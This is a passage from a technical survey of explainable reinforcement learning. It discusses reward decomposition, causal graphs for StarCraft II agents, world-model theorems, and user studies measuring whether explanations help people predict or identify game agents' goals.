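To produce such a list, Towers and colleagues give the network one output for the reward expected at each of the next N steps and a last one for all the reward after that. They prove that the outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. They train each output to match the neighbouring output one step later. For example, the reward expected three steps from now should equal the reward expected two steps ahead once the agent has taken its next step, multiplied once more by the discount factor. When they trained only the total, the separate outputs were wrong, as one would expect if many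 different sequences of rewards have the same sum.

The method needs a modified agent, which can be trained to copy an existing one. Towers and colleagues trained new agents to copy existing Deep Q-Network agents for three Atari games before letting them play. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly more than the originals, with 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The explanations describe the new agents, whose Q-values are close to the originals' but not identical.

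In Space Invaders, an agent that predicted 40 steps ahead expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the time it takes to fire again. It was confident about the first two rewards but spread its expectation of the third and fourth over several steps. We can read these expected rewards as probabilities only because each reward in the game counted as either 0 or 1. With rewards of other sizes, an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or a 50% chance of a reward of 1.

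In Seaquest, firing now brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting, and after that the two futures were the same. This is a good answer to "why fire now?", since the agent would have lost only time by waiting. In Breakout, gradient saliency maps for each future reward showed that the ball mattered most for the next step and the bricks for a reward 40 steps away. That seems reasonable, but it wasn't tested by moving the ball or bricks. A later user study tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from a temporal decomposition.

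*TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that combines the two kinds of split. A language model rewrites the program that calculates the reward so that it returns each type of reward separately, and a simulator then shows when each type should arrive.

### Predictions for an agent that has finished training

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) predict both rewards and events for an already trained policy. They keep the policy fixed and train a separate explainer to estimate the total discounted reward up to each future step. The difference between the totals for two consecutive steps, with the discount removed, is the reward the policy can expect at the later step. If the explainer counts an event instead of adding up rewards, the same calculation gives the probability of the event at that step.

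One test used a taxi that can run out of fuel. The taxi uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. With 10 units left, the explainer predicted a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first and not collect the passenger until about step 18. Comparing the two predictions shows the user the fuel level at which the policy switches to refuelling first.

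Van der Waa and colleagues' method, which follows the most likely sequence of events, would miss some of this. On any one move the taxi probably won't get stuck, so the most likely sequence contains no delays. But the chance of making ten moves without a delay is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

The method shows that actions can be explained by their future outcomes after training, provided the explainer can collect new experience of the game. This doesn't contradict Yau and colleagues' theorem, which limits what the Q-values alone can reveal. The two methods also answer different questions. For the blackjack agent that expected to go bust almost every time, an explainer with enough practice draws would correctly predict a 38 per cent chance of going bust, but the user still wouldn't know why the agent stopped.

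Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities for the taxi, and the explainer's average squared error was below 0.001 for every event. But for actions the policy chose, the explainer's largest error was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions the policy rejected, which users ask about in "why not?" questions, the largest error for one event was 0.78.

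## StarCraft II: a causal graph of what actions bring about

The explainer for the fuel-limited taxi could predict when the taxi would refuel and when it would collect its passenger, but a list of predicted events doesn't show how one leads to another. In a game where a player builds one thing to be able to build the next, that link is often the reason for a move. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposed answering "why?" and "why not?" from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second.

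The main test used a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy the enemy's base. This version had nine state variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine, and attack.

### A graph with actions on its arrows

The nodes of the graph are quantities that a player would name, such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks, the agent's units, and the enemy units and buildings it has destroyed. Each arrow is labeled with an action, because one quantity affects the other only when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of units only when the agent trains a marine. Madumal and colleagues call this an action influence graph. The chains of arrows end at the destroyed units and buildings, which stand for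 the reward.

People draw the arrows by hand. A program then fits an equation for each variable and each action that changes it, using records of the agent's play. A recorded step in which the agent trained a marine updates only the equations for training marines. If S is the number of depots, B the number of barracks and $A_n$ the number of units, an invented result might be:

$$A_n=8S+7B$$

This equation predicts 22 units with one depot and two barracks, and 38 if there are three depots instead. The real equations only have to be accurate enough to compare such cases, and for StarCraft II, linear equations worked about as well as neural networks. The team lists the assumption of linearity and the small number of variables as limitations.

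### One "why" and one "why not"

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed ten enemy units and seven buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a user asks why. The program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward:

supply depots → own units → destroyed units and buildings

A long chain would overwhelm the user, so the program keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the reward, and the reward. This chain is short enough to keep whole. The program's answer is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, and therefore more units, so that it could destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

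The user then asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The program follows the causal chain for that action, from barracks to own units to the same reward. It then looks for conditions under which building barracks would have been better. Here, the agent would need three depots instead of one, with everything else unchanged. The program puts only the difference between the two cases, the number of depots, into a template. This produces the explanation that building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

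The template leaves out the most useful part, that the agent would have built barracks with three depots. The paper also doesn't fully explain where the number three comes from. Its formal definition keeps the variables that lead to the rejected action at their current values and simulates the variables that follow the action, which would change the numbers of barracks and units but not the number of depots. Elsewhere the paper describes three as the best number of depots at that moment.

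### What 120 people could predict

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups of 30. All watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations. Another read explanations from an older method, which gave the variable an action was likely to increase. The other two groups could ask "why?" and "why not?" and got answers from the causal graph, along with a picture of the relevant part. One of these groups saw a more detailed graph that included smaller actions.

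Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
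| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal graph did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the older method (p = 0.034). The detailed graph did not do significantly better than either. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine chains they had seen separately.

On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the causal answers as more complete, more sufficient in detail and more satisfying than the older method's. Compared with no explanation, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in how well people felt they understood. Trust did not differ significantly on any of four measures, although the abstract gives the impression that the explanations improved it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy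 player. If it isn't, an explanation that raised trust would have been misleading.

The prediction scores are hard to interpret because participants may have learned more about the game than about this agent from the explanations. They rated their own experience of StarCraft II at about 2 out of 5, and someone who learns that depots make room for more units can predict the moves of any sensible player.

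### Naming the action that comes next

The same team's *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) began with how people explain such an agent. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations. Apart from the agent's actions and the features of the game, they most often mentioned something the agent would do later. One wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

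A distal explanation also names a later action that the present one enables. A small neural network, trained on recorded sequences of play, predicts which future action depends most on the present one. Suppose the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The earlier system would answer that a marine gives the agent more units. The new one would add that having more units enables the agent to attack.

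Ninety people tried the explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person saw every scenario and every kind of explanation, in different pairings, and answered four questions per scenario. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
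| Building together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but better than causal explanations only in the building task. In that task, the researchers asked participants what they would do next to help the agent. An explanation that names the agent's next important action nearly gives them the answer. That makes it useful to a teammate, but the result doesn't show that people understood the agent's reasons.

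The study also only weakly supports the earlier finding that causal explanations beat no explanation. The difference was significant only when people watched the agent fight, and only on one of two statistical tests (p = 0.019 and p = 0.056). The test with the significant result treats each participant's four answers as if they came from four different people.

### The game's causes and the agent's reasons

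Researchers drew the graph from their own knowledge of the game, and the agent never uses it. The distal paper acknowledges that the fitted equations therefore model the environment, not the policy, and show why an action "would be a good idea, rather than why the agent chose it".

If an agent built a depot every two minutes by the game clock, the program would still explain that the agent wanted more depots in order to have more units. The "why not?" answer at least makes a testable prediction. If it is correct, an agent given three depots at once should switch to building barracks, whereas a clock-driven agent would build another depot. The published experiments don't include this intervention.

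Madumal and colleagues tested whether their equations could predict the agent's next action in ordinary play. For each equation, they compared the predicted value of a variable with its actual value. They predicted the action linked to the largest difference, assuming that the agent plays well and takes the action with the most effect. These predictions were right 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, and between 57 and 86 per cent of the time in five other tasks, using the best type of equation for each. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, criticises the low accuracy and the need for a graph drawn in advance.

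The distal system trains a small decision tree to copy the agent's choices, so that its explanations reflect the agent's decisions more closely. The tree predicted the next action better in all six tasks, with between 68 and 97 per cent accuracy. But the system then removes any variable in the tree's reasons that is not on the graph's causal chain for the action. In one example, the tree's reasons for building a depot are that the agent has four units and one barracks, but the final explanation includes only the units. Because the graph has no arrow from the clock to anything, the same filter could remove the clock from explanations of the clock-driven agent, even though the clock is the true reason for its actions. The filter therefore makes explanations more sensible by removing evidence that an agent relies on a shortcut.

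### Learning the graph from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, have a program find the arrows. Their predictive world model is sparse, so each variable depends on only a few others. Every arrow runs from a variable or action at one step to a variable at the next, so the program knows its direction in advance. It only has to decide whether the arrow exists. If $u_i$ is one input, $v_j$ is a variable at the next step and $u_{-i}$ stands for all the other inputs, the rule is:

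$$u_i\to v_j\quad\text{if } u_i \text{ and } v_j \text{ are still dependent once } u_{-i} \text{ is known}$$

For example, the number of depots and the game time both rise during play. If the number of depots at the next step depends only on the current number and whether the agent builds one, knowing the time does not help predict it, so the program draws no arrow from time to depots. When Yu and colleagues skipped this step and relied on attention weights alone, the explanations included the false claim that the number of depots naturally grows with time. In a test environment with misleading correlations, the full method recovered 99.3 per cent of the true dependencies, and attention alone recovered 90.0 per cent.

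The program explains an action by simulating the most likely future and keeping the paths that lead from the action to a reward. In a StarCraft II task where the agent earns a point for each marine, the program correctly found that barracks require depots and produce marines.

The graph had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money in StarCraft II. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's experience, which included too few attempts to build more workers. The missing arrow can help explain the agent's actions. Its policy trained on futures simulated by this same model, so if the model did not connect workers with income, the policy had little reason to build them. Correcting the graph by hand would make it describe the game more accurately, but would obscure what the agent had learned from. A belief map keeps an agent's mistakes for the same reason.

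The graph is still only indirectly linked to the policy, a separate neural network that doesn't use the graph when it acts. In another test, on a lunar lander, the researchers fitted the graph only after training the policy, so the graph could not have influenced it. People also still chose the variables, reducing the hundreds that StarCraft II's interface supplies to six: workers, marines, barracks, depots, money and time. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller's *CausalXRL* has the same limitation.

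### What a capable agent must have learned

If every capable agent had to contain a causal model of its environment, researchers might extract that model instead of drawing their own. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that certain kinds of agents must have learned such a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must keep making good decisions after someone changes the environment. They prove that anyone who can see the agent's best decisions under a large enough set of changes can work out the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's success.

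Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it lowers the agent's reward by 1 and getting wet lowers it by 2, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain is above 0.5. A researcher makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. As q rises, the agent starts carrying the umbrella at 0.375. If the natural chance of rain is r, then 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so r = 0.2. The researcher then forces a barometer to read "low" and repeats the test. If the agent still switches at 0.375, the reading has no effect on the rain. An agent that had learned only that low readings accompany rain would switch at a lower q than it should.

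The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must know which change has occurred, and must cope with changes to every relevant variable and with random mixtures of those changes. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result can fail in rare, finely balanced cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is only approximate and may omit weak causes. The agent's decision also must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Building barracks changes the rest of the game, so the theorem does not cover StarCraft II or the other games. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, reaches the same conclusion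 "even under mediation", that is, when actions do affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions change the environment. Their agent can see the full state and accepts many different goals, each of which may require several steps in order. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. If the agent succeeds at goals of up to n steps with at least a share 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, its choices reveal the probability P of each next state after each action. The error is at most:

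$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent with P = 0.5, the maximum error is 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the agent must try it ten times. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r. With r = 6, more than six successes is the likelier outcome, at 65 per cent. With r = 7, at most seven is likelier, at 62 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches goals at r = 7, and from this switch an observer can infer that the action succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The same method cannot recover the probability from an agent that only pursues goals for the next step, because such an agent can choose the best action without knowing the exact probabilities.

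In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) address related cases. The second concerns decisions under uncertainty.

### Why a recoverable model is not yet a reason

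Most agents that researchers try to explain don't meet the conditions of either theorem. The StarCraft II agent pursues one fixed reward and can't accept new goals. Many game agents also fail after small changes, as one object-based Pong agent did when researchers hid the opponent's paddle. The theorems don't imply that such an agent contains an accurate model.

Even when they apply, the recovered model may be unreadable. In the 20-state experiment, it is a table of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A game like StarCraft II would need vastly more, and someone would still have to group them into variables such as "barracks". The table may also lack causal information, because when two variables change together, the probabilities of the next state don't generally show which one affects the other. Richens and Everitt's method recovers a graph, but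 its nodes are variables that the researcher already knows how to change.

The existence of the model also does not show that the agent uses it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues use the term for information recoverable from the agent's choices, and state that their proof does not show how the agent uses it. A tide table contains enough information to estimate the length of the lunar month, but a sailor can look up high water without calculating anything about the moon. An agent could likewise store good responses to thousands of goals and look up the right one.

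Their method also aims to recover how the environment really works, not what the agent believes about it. They show that it would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted almost perfectly by that model's standards. The agent's own model would be more useful for explaining mistakes, such as those of the blackjack agent that expected to go bust almost every time. But this result assumes that the agent has such a model and acts on it, which an explanation needs to establish.

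The better two agents are at the same game, the more alike the models recovered from them will be. Two perfect agents would yield the same probabilities even if one sought diamonds and the other hoarded items, so those probabilities could not explain why the agents acted differently. Showing that an internal model produced a particular move would require intervening inside the network, as was done with the Sokoban agent's plans.

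## Ms. Pac-Man: can people tell an agent's goal from its explanation?

Someone debugging an agent may need to know which goal it is pursuing, and a model of the game's rules can't show that. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tests whether people can work out an agent's goal from an explanation, a task called goal identification. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards, so they knew the correct answers. They then showed people an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which goal that agent was pursuing.

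| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill has turned it blue |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

The last goal is deliberately irrational, because the team wanted to know whether people could spot behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

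Participants saw four kinds of explanation. The first, dataset similarity, searches the agent's training for a situation like the current one and shows a video of what the agent did from there. The second uses text and a chart to show the agent's expected reward at each of the next 40 steps, which requires splitting its Q-value by time. The third is a sentence naming the agent's next action. The fourth is a SARFA saliency map.

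The team recruited 100 people online, and each answered four questions per kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Guessing among the four goals would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident", and understanding is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped people understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Felt understanding |
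|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers, guessing would usually give a score between 21 and 29 per cent, so neither the action sentence nor the saliency map had a detectable benefit. Individual scores followed the same pattern. If 100 people guessed, about 5 would get at least three of the four questions right. In the study, 44 people did so with the video, 9 with future rewards, 8 with the action sentence and 5 with the SARFA saliency map.

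### One goal carries the second-best score

The result for expected rewards depends largely on the agent that was trying to lose a life. People recognised it 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent for the agents with the other three goals. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign of the rewards alone.

People did not use all the information in the chart. An agent rewarded for surviving expects a steady 0.5 per step before discounting, one that eats dots expects frequent rewards of 1, and one that hunts pills and ghosts expects rarer rewards. Someone who knew the reward rules could often have told all four agents apart. So people failed at least partly because they did not understand what they were shown, and several commented that the explanations or the task confused them.

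A sentence such as "the agent moves left" is easy to understand but doesn't reveal the agent's goal, because moving left can serve any of the four goals. People identified the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time from such sentences, but they also chose "survive" for 36 per cent of all the agents. Someone who ignored the sentences and answered "survive" at that rate would be right about the surviving agent 36 per cent of the time, so much of the apparent success came from a preference for that answer.

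With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. The researchers suggest that, for each goal, the network relied on different parts of the screen than people expected. A saliency map also doesn't show whether the agent is approaching or avoiding a highlighted object. A ghost could be equally bright whether the agent is fleeing it or running into it.

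Even with the videos, people had trouble telling some goals apart. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5 per cent of the time. They mistook the dot-eater for the hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two agents' behaviour overlaps because an agent has to cross many dots to reach a pill.

### Feeling sure and being right

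People were confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, and fewer than a quarter of those answers were right. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for the videos, from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. The five "very unconfident" answers don't fit this trend, but they are too few to matter. The paper reports the reverse trend for the action sentences, with accuracy falling as confidence rose. That is too strong, because accuracy stayed between 28.6 and 29.7 per cent across the three middle confidence levels, and only 57 answers fell outside them.

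People's ratings of each method were also a poor guide to accuracy. They felt they understood the agent's goal almost equally well from the action sentences and the videos, but identified it correctly nearly twice as often with the videos. They rated the expected rewards lowest, though that method had the second-highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that self-reports cannot show whether an explanation works. They cite two earlier studies that also trained agents on different rewards. One asked people which agent they preferred, and the other asked which sources of reward mattered most to an agent. Both reportedly found the same gap between confidence and performance.

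Time spent on the survey was also a weak predictor of accuracy, with a positive correlation of 0.33. With the action sentences, correct answers took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), but one such result among four tests could easily be chance.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The study compares four explanations that differ in both content and medium. The best was a video that showed several seconds of play, and the worst was a still image about a single action. This result could mean that people need information about the future, that they understand videos better than pictures, or that they can guess an agent's goal by watching it play. A follow-up study could separate these possibilities by presenting expected rewards as a video overlay or describing the similar situation in text. It could also include a video of ordinary play, chosen without searching for a similar situation,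 to test whether the search helps.

The study also can't show which representation an agent needs, because all four agents were Deep Q-Networks with the same vision network, trained from pixels for 10 million steps. Testing this would require training a pixel agent, an object-based agent and an agent with a concept bottleneck on the same four rewards, then explaining all of them in the same medium. It would also require more than one game, since participants may already know how people play Ms. Pac-Man.

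The scoring treats the reward used in training as the agent's goal, but the researchers acknowledge that their agents sometimes made poor moves for their goals. If an agent rewarded for eating dots had mostly learned to stay alive, a faithful explanation would lead people to answer "survive", and their answer would be marked wrong. The test also gave people four candidate goals to choose from, which someone debugging a real agent wouldn't have. Three of the four explanations came from the lead author's earlier work, and the fourth ranked last. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a good reason for another team to repeat the test.

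Testing whether people can identify an agent's goal would not reveal whether its explanation of a particular move is false. For example, the Amidar agent whose play depended on the displayed score could look on video like any other agent collecting points. People could name its goal correctly without learning that a change to the score display might get it killed.

### Predicting a move, describing an agent, finding a fault

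According to the same paper, a survey of 74 works on explainable reinforcement learning found only 16 with user studies. Those studies used very different tests. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, and compares the available tasks.

The most common task is predicting the agent's next action, which is easy to score because researchers only need to run the agent. But the answer may be easy to guess, and an agent that takes thousands of actions can make the same next move for very different purposes, so people can predict the move correctly while misunderstanding the agent's goal. The task also can't be used to test explanations that name the next action, since they give away the answer. People can also predict correctly without understanding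 the particular agent. In the StarCraft II study, they may have relied on what the explanations taught them about the game.

Anderson and colleagues asked the same people to predict an agent's actions and to describe how it worked. In their strategy game, the agent attacked one of four quarters of the map at each of 14 decision points, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing them for damage to itself or its allies. Before each attack, participants predicted which quarter the agent would choose, and then they saw what it did. Some also saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. At the end, participants described the agent's method in writing, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of concepts.

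Participants who saw both kinds of explanation gave better descriptions than those who saw neither. The results for predictions were much less favourable, and no group improved over the session. At four decision points, at least three-quarters of the participants who saw no explanations still predicted correctly. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing.

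At three points, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations gave that reason, while one with both tried to account for the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and a supposed preference for healthier enemies. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A study that measured only descriptions would have missed this overload, though measuring only predictions could have led to the conclusion that the explanations were useless.

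The descriptions also revealed a fault in the agent. Its Q-values for attacking enemies often included large expected penalties for hitting friends, although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had another choice. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the learning algorithm, SARSA, which estimates rewards for the agent's behaviour during training, including random moves made to explore. Some of those moves hit friends, and the expected penalties remained in the Q-values after training, when the agent no longer made random moves.

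Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is good evidence that a split Q-value can reveal something hard to see in the agent's play. A video, the kind of explanation that did best in Ms. Pac-Man, would probably not have revealed it. But only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars reported the fault, so displaying it was not enough for most of them.

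Asking people to find an agent's faults is close to what a developer needs, but researchers can score the answers only for faults they already know about. If they count only correct detections, they will also fail to notice when an explanation makes people suspicious of sound agents. A fair test would include agents without the fault and count false alarms.

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking participants which change to the situation would alter the agent's action. In their example, a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons, and the participant chooses between changes such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the farmer. Researchers can check the answer by making the change and running the agent, so this is the human test most closely tied to the agent's actual reasons, although it would miss any influence that the offered changes don't involve. The test is also unfair for comparing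 explanations if one of them is a counterfactual, because that explanation may contain the answer.

They recommend that every study include a group with no explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as the no-explanation condition. If so, the action sentences in the Ms. Pac-Man study were the baseline. Expected rewards beat it by about 6 percentage points, and SARFA fell about 6 points below it.

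### Ratings and shared work

Many studies instead ask people how much they like an explanation. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people and analysed answers from the 183 who took at least five minutes. Participants saw a robot act and then read an explanation based on either Q-values or the chance of success. For example, the explanation for turning right would be either that the action had a Q-value of 0.621 or that it gave the robot an 89.7 per cent chance of reaching the table.

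The 84 participants who knew least about machine learning rated the Q-value explanations 1.94 out of 10 for usefulness and the probability explanations 7.56. The 22 self-described experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. This is strong evidence that non-experts prefer explanations worded as probabilities, but Cruz and colleagues didn't test whether those explanations helped people understand the robot better.

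One of their ways of calculating the probability shows why that matters. If R is the total reward for completing the task, they estimate the chance of success as follows, and cut off values below 0 or above 1:

$$\hat P=1+\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}$$

For Q = 0.621 and R = 1, the formula gives 0.897, the probability in the example. The two explanations can therefore contain the same information on different scales. The probability can also be wrong. Suppose a robot is certain to reach the table and earn its only reward, 1, after five more steps, and γ is 0.9. Its Q-value is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which the formula converts into an 89 per cent chance of success, although the true chance is 100 per cent. The delay in the reward lowers the Q-value, and the formula converts that reduction into a risk of failure. Participants had no way to detect such an error, so a satisfaction rating would not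 reveal it.

Most participants in the study by Peng and colleagues said that long-term explanations made the text-adventure agent's goals clearer. Their answers show how well they felt they understood the agent, which was a poor guide to accuracy in Ms. Pac-Man. Zhang and colleagues collected both ratings and a measure of accuracy for their causal graphs in MicroRTS. Participants rated their trust above 4, where 4 means "somewhat agree", and those with access to a graph of the local situation also answered more multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

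Researchers can also measure how well people perform a task with the system's help. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of planning software, paid its 131 participants a bonus of up to £5 based on the quality of their best plan, which gave them a reason to use the explanations properly. However, the study kept only participants who had used the explanation interface at least once and had reached a solvable plan, so its results may not apply to people who would ignore the explanations or get stuck. Joint performance is the right measure if the aim is better teamwork, but it would not reveal when an explanation gives good advice but a false account of the agent. The saliency maps of chess positions may have done this when they helped players find strong moves.

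### Size and speed as substitutes for readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers estimate readability without them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, assume that people understand a policy if they can work through it themselves. They estimate the effort of working out one action by hand from the time a computer takes to choose it, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the size of the program in bytes.

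The researchers trained about 40,000 simple policies, including decision trees, weighted sums and small neural networks, to copy the actions of neural network agents. Ready-made software can hide a policy's complexity behind a single command, so they rewrote each policy as plain Python with every calculation spelled out, a step they call unfolding. Without unfolding, large and small policies of the same type got similar scores.

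One of their printed examples is for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. If x is the car's position and v its velocity, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Do nothing | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

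At x = −0.5 with the car moving right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and the program pushes left. Anyone can do this arithmetic, and a few trials suggest that the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. But nothing in the program shows that this builds up speed for the climb, so even a short, fast program can leave out the reason for an action.

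The two measures often ranked policies differently. Trees scored better than neural networks on time, because choosing an action uses only one path through the tree. On size, networks could score better than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues count this as support for their method, because earlier user studies favoured trees while others had argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. This support is weak, because if one measure favours trees and the other can favour networks, almost any finding about people will match at least one of them. The team did not ask anyone to read the 40,000 policies.

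Their results do suggest that the observation matters a great deal. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be on either measure. Some readable policies solved Pong, whose object list has 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, whose list has 180. These lists came from OCAtari, so every number had a meaning before the measurement began.

Measuring time and size would not reveal a loss of that meaning, because the program could be just as short and fast if someone replaced the object positions with unnamed network features. Replacing a code such as "s[0]" with "position" would help any human reader, but it would make the program larger and therefore less readable by the size measure.

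In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) use computer tests for a different purpose, to compare methods that rank the features of an observation by importance. They argue that people tend to favour simple explanations, so human evaluators may reward persuasive ones. Their benchmark measures fidelity and stability on six games, including Pong, Breakout and a commercial basketball game whose state has 520 values.

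Two of the fidelity tests replace either the most or the least important features with a fixed value, such as zero, and count how often the agent still takes the same action. Two more make smaller changes and measure how much the agent's output shifts. The stability test checks whether the explanation stays similar when the observation changes slightly.

Like the deletion tests for saliency maps, these tests depend on the replacement value. In Cart Pole, one of the benchmark's games, a pole angle of zero means the pole is perfectly upright, so setting the angle to zero gives the agent false information instead of removing information. A method that always ranks the same feature first would score perfectly on stability even if its ranking didn't depend on the agent. None of the tests measures whether a person can understand the result, or whether the ranking leaves out how the features were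 combined. XRL-Bench also covers only explanations by feature importance, so it can't compare them with belief maps, causal graphs or videos.

### Reading a tree whose features have no names

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had people do the kind of calculation that Kohler and colleagues timed on a computer. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, used a neural network to compress each screen into 16 numbers, and then fitted a decision tree to one agent's choices. Fifty participants received feature values for four situations and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The team recorded their accuracy and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

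In the paper's worked example, the reader checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that none of the features has a meaning a player would recognise. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing whether feature 13 has anything to do with a ghost. The accuracy score measures only whether people can follow the tree, so it would not detect this failure.

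The published questions also don't seem to match the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but none for feature 13, which the tree tests first. Many of these values are in the thousands, while those in the worked example are all below 12. The participants may have used a different version of the tree.

Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. They present the human study's results only as charts, and the study had no comparison group that received a different explanation or none. The trust ratings therefore can't show that the tree increased trust, let alone that the trust was justified. The test also concerns only the tree, not the original agent.

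The study's other results show that a perfect copy of an agent can reveal little about it. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action at all 173,506 recorded steps, so its tree has a single leaf, "always action 8". The tree matches the agent every time and takes a moment to read, and it would score almost perfectly on agreement, size, speed and stability. People could use it to predict every move, but they still wouldn't know why the agent had learned to play that way.
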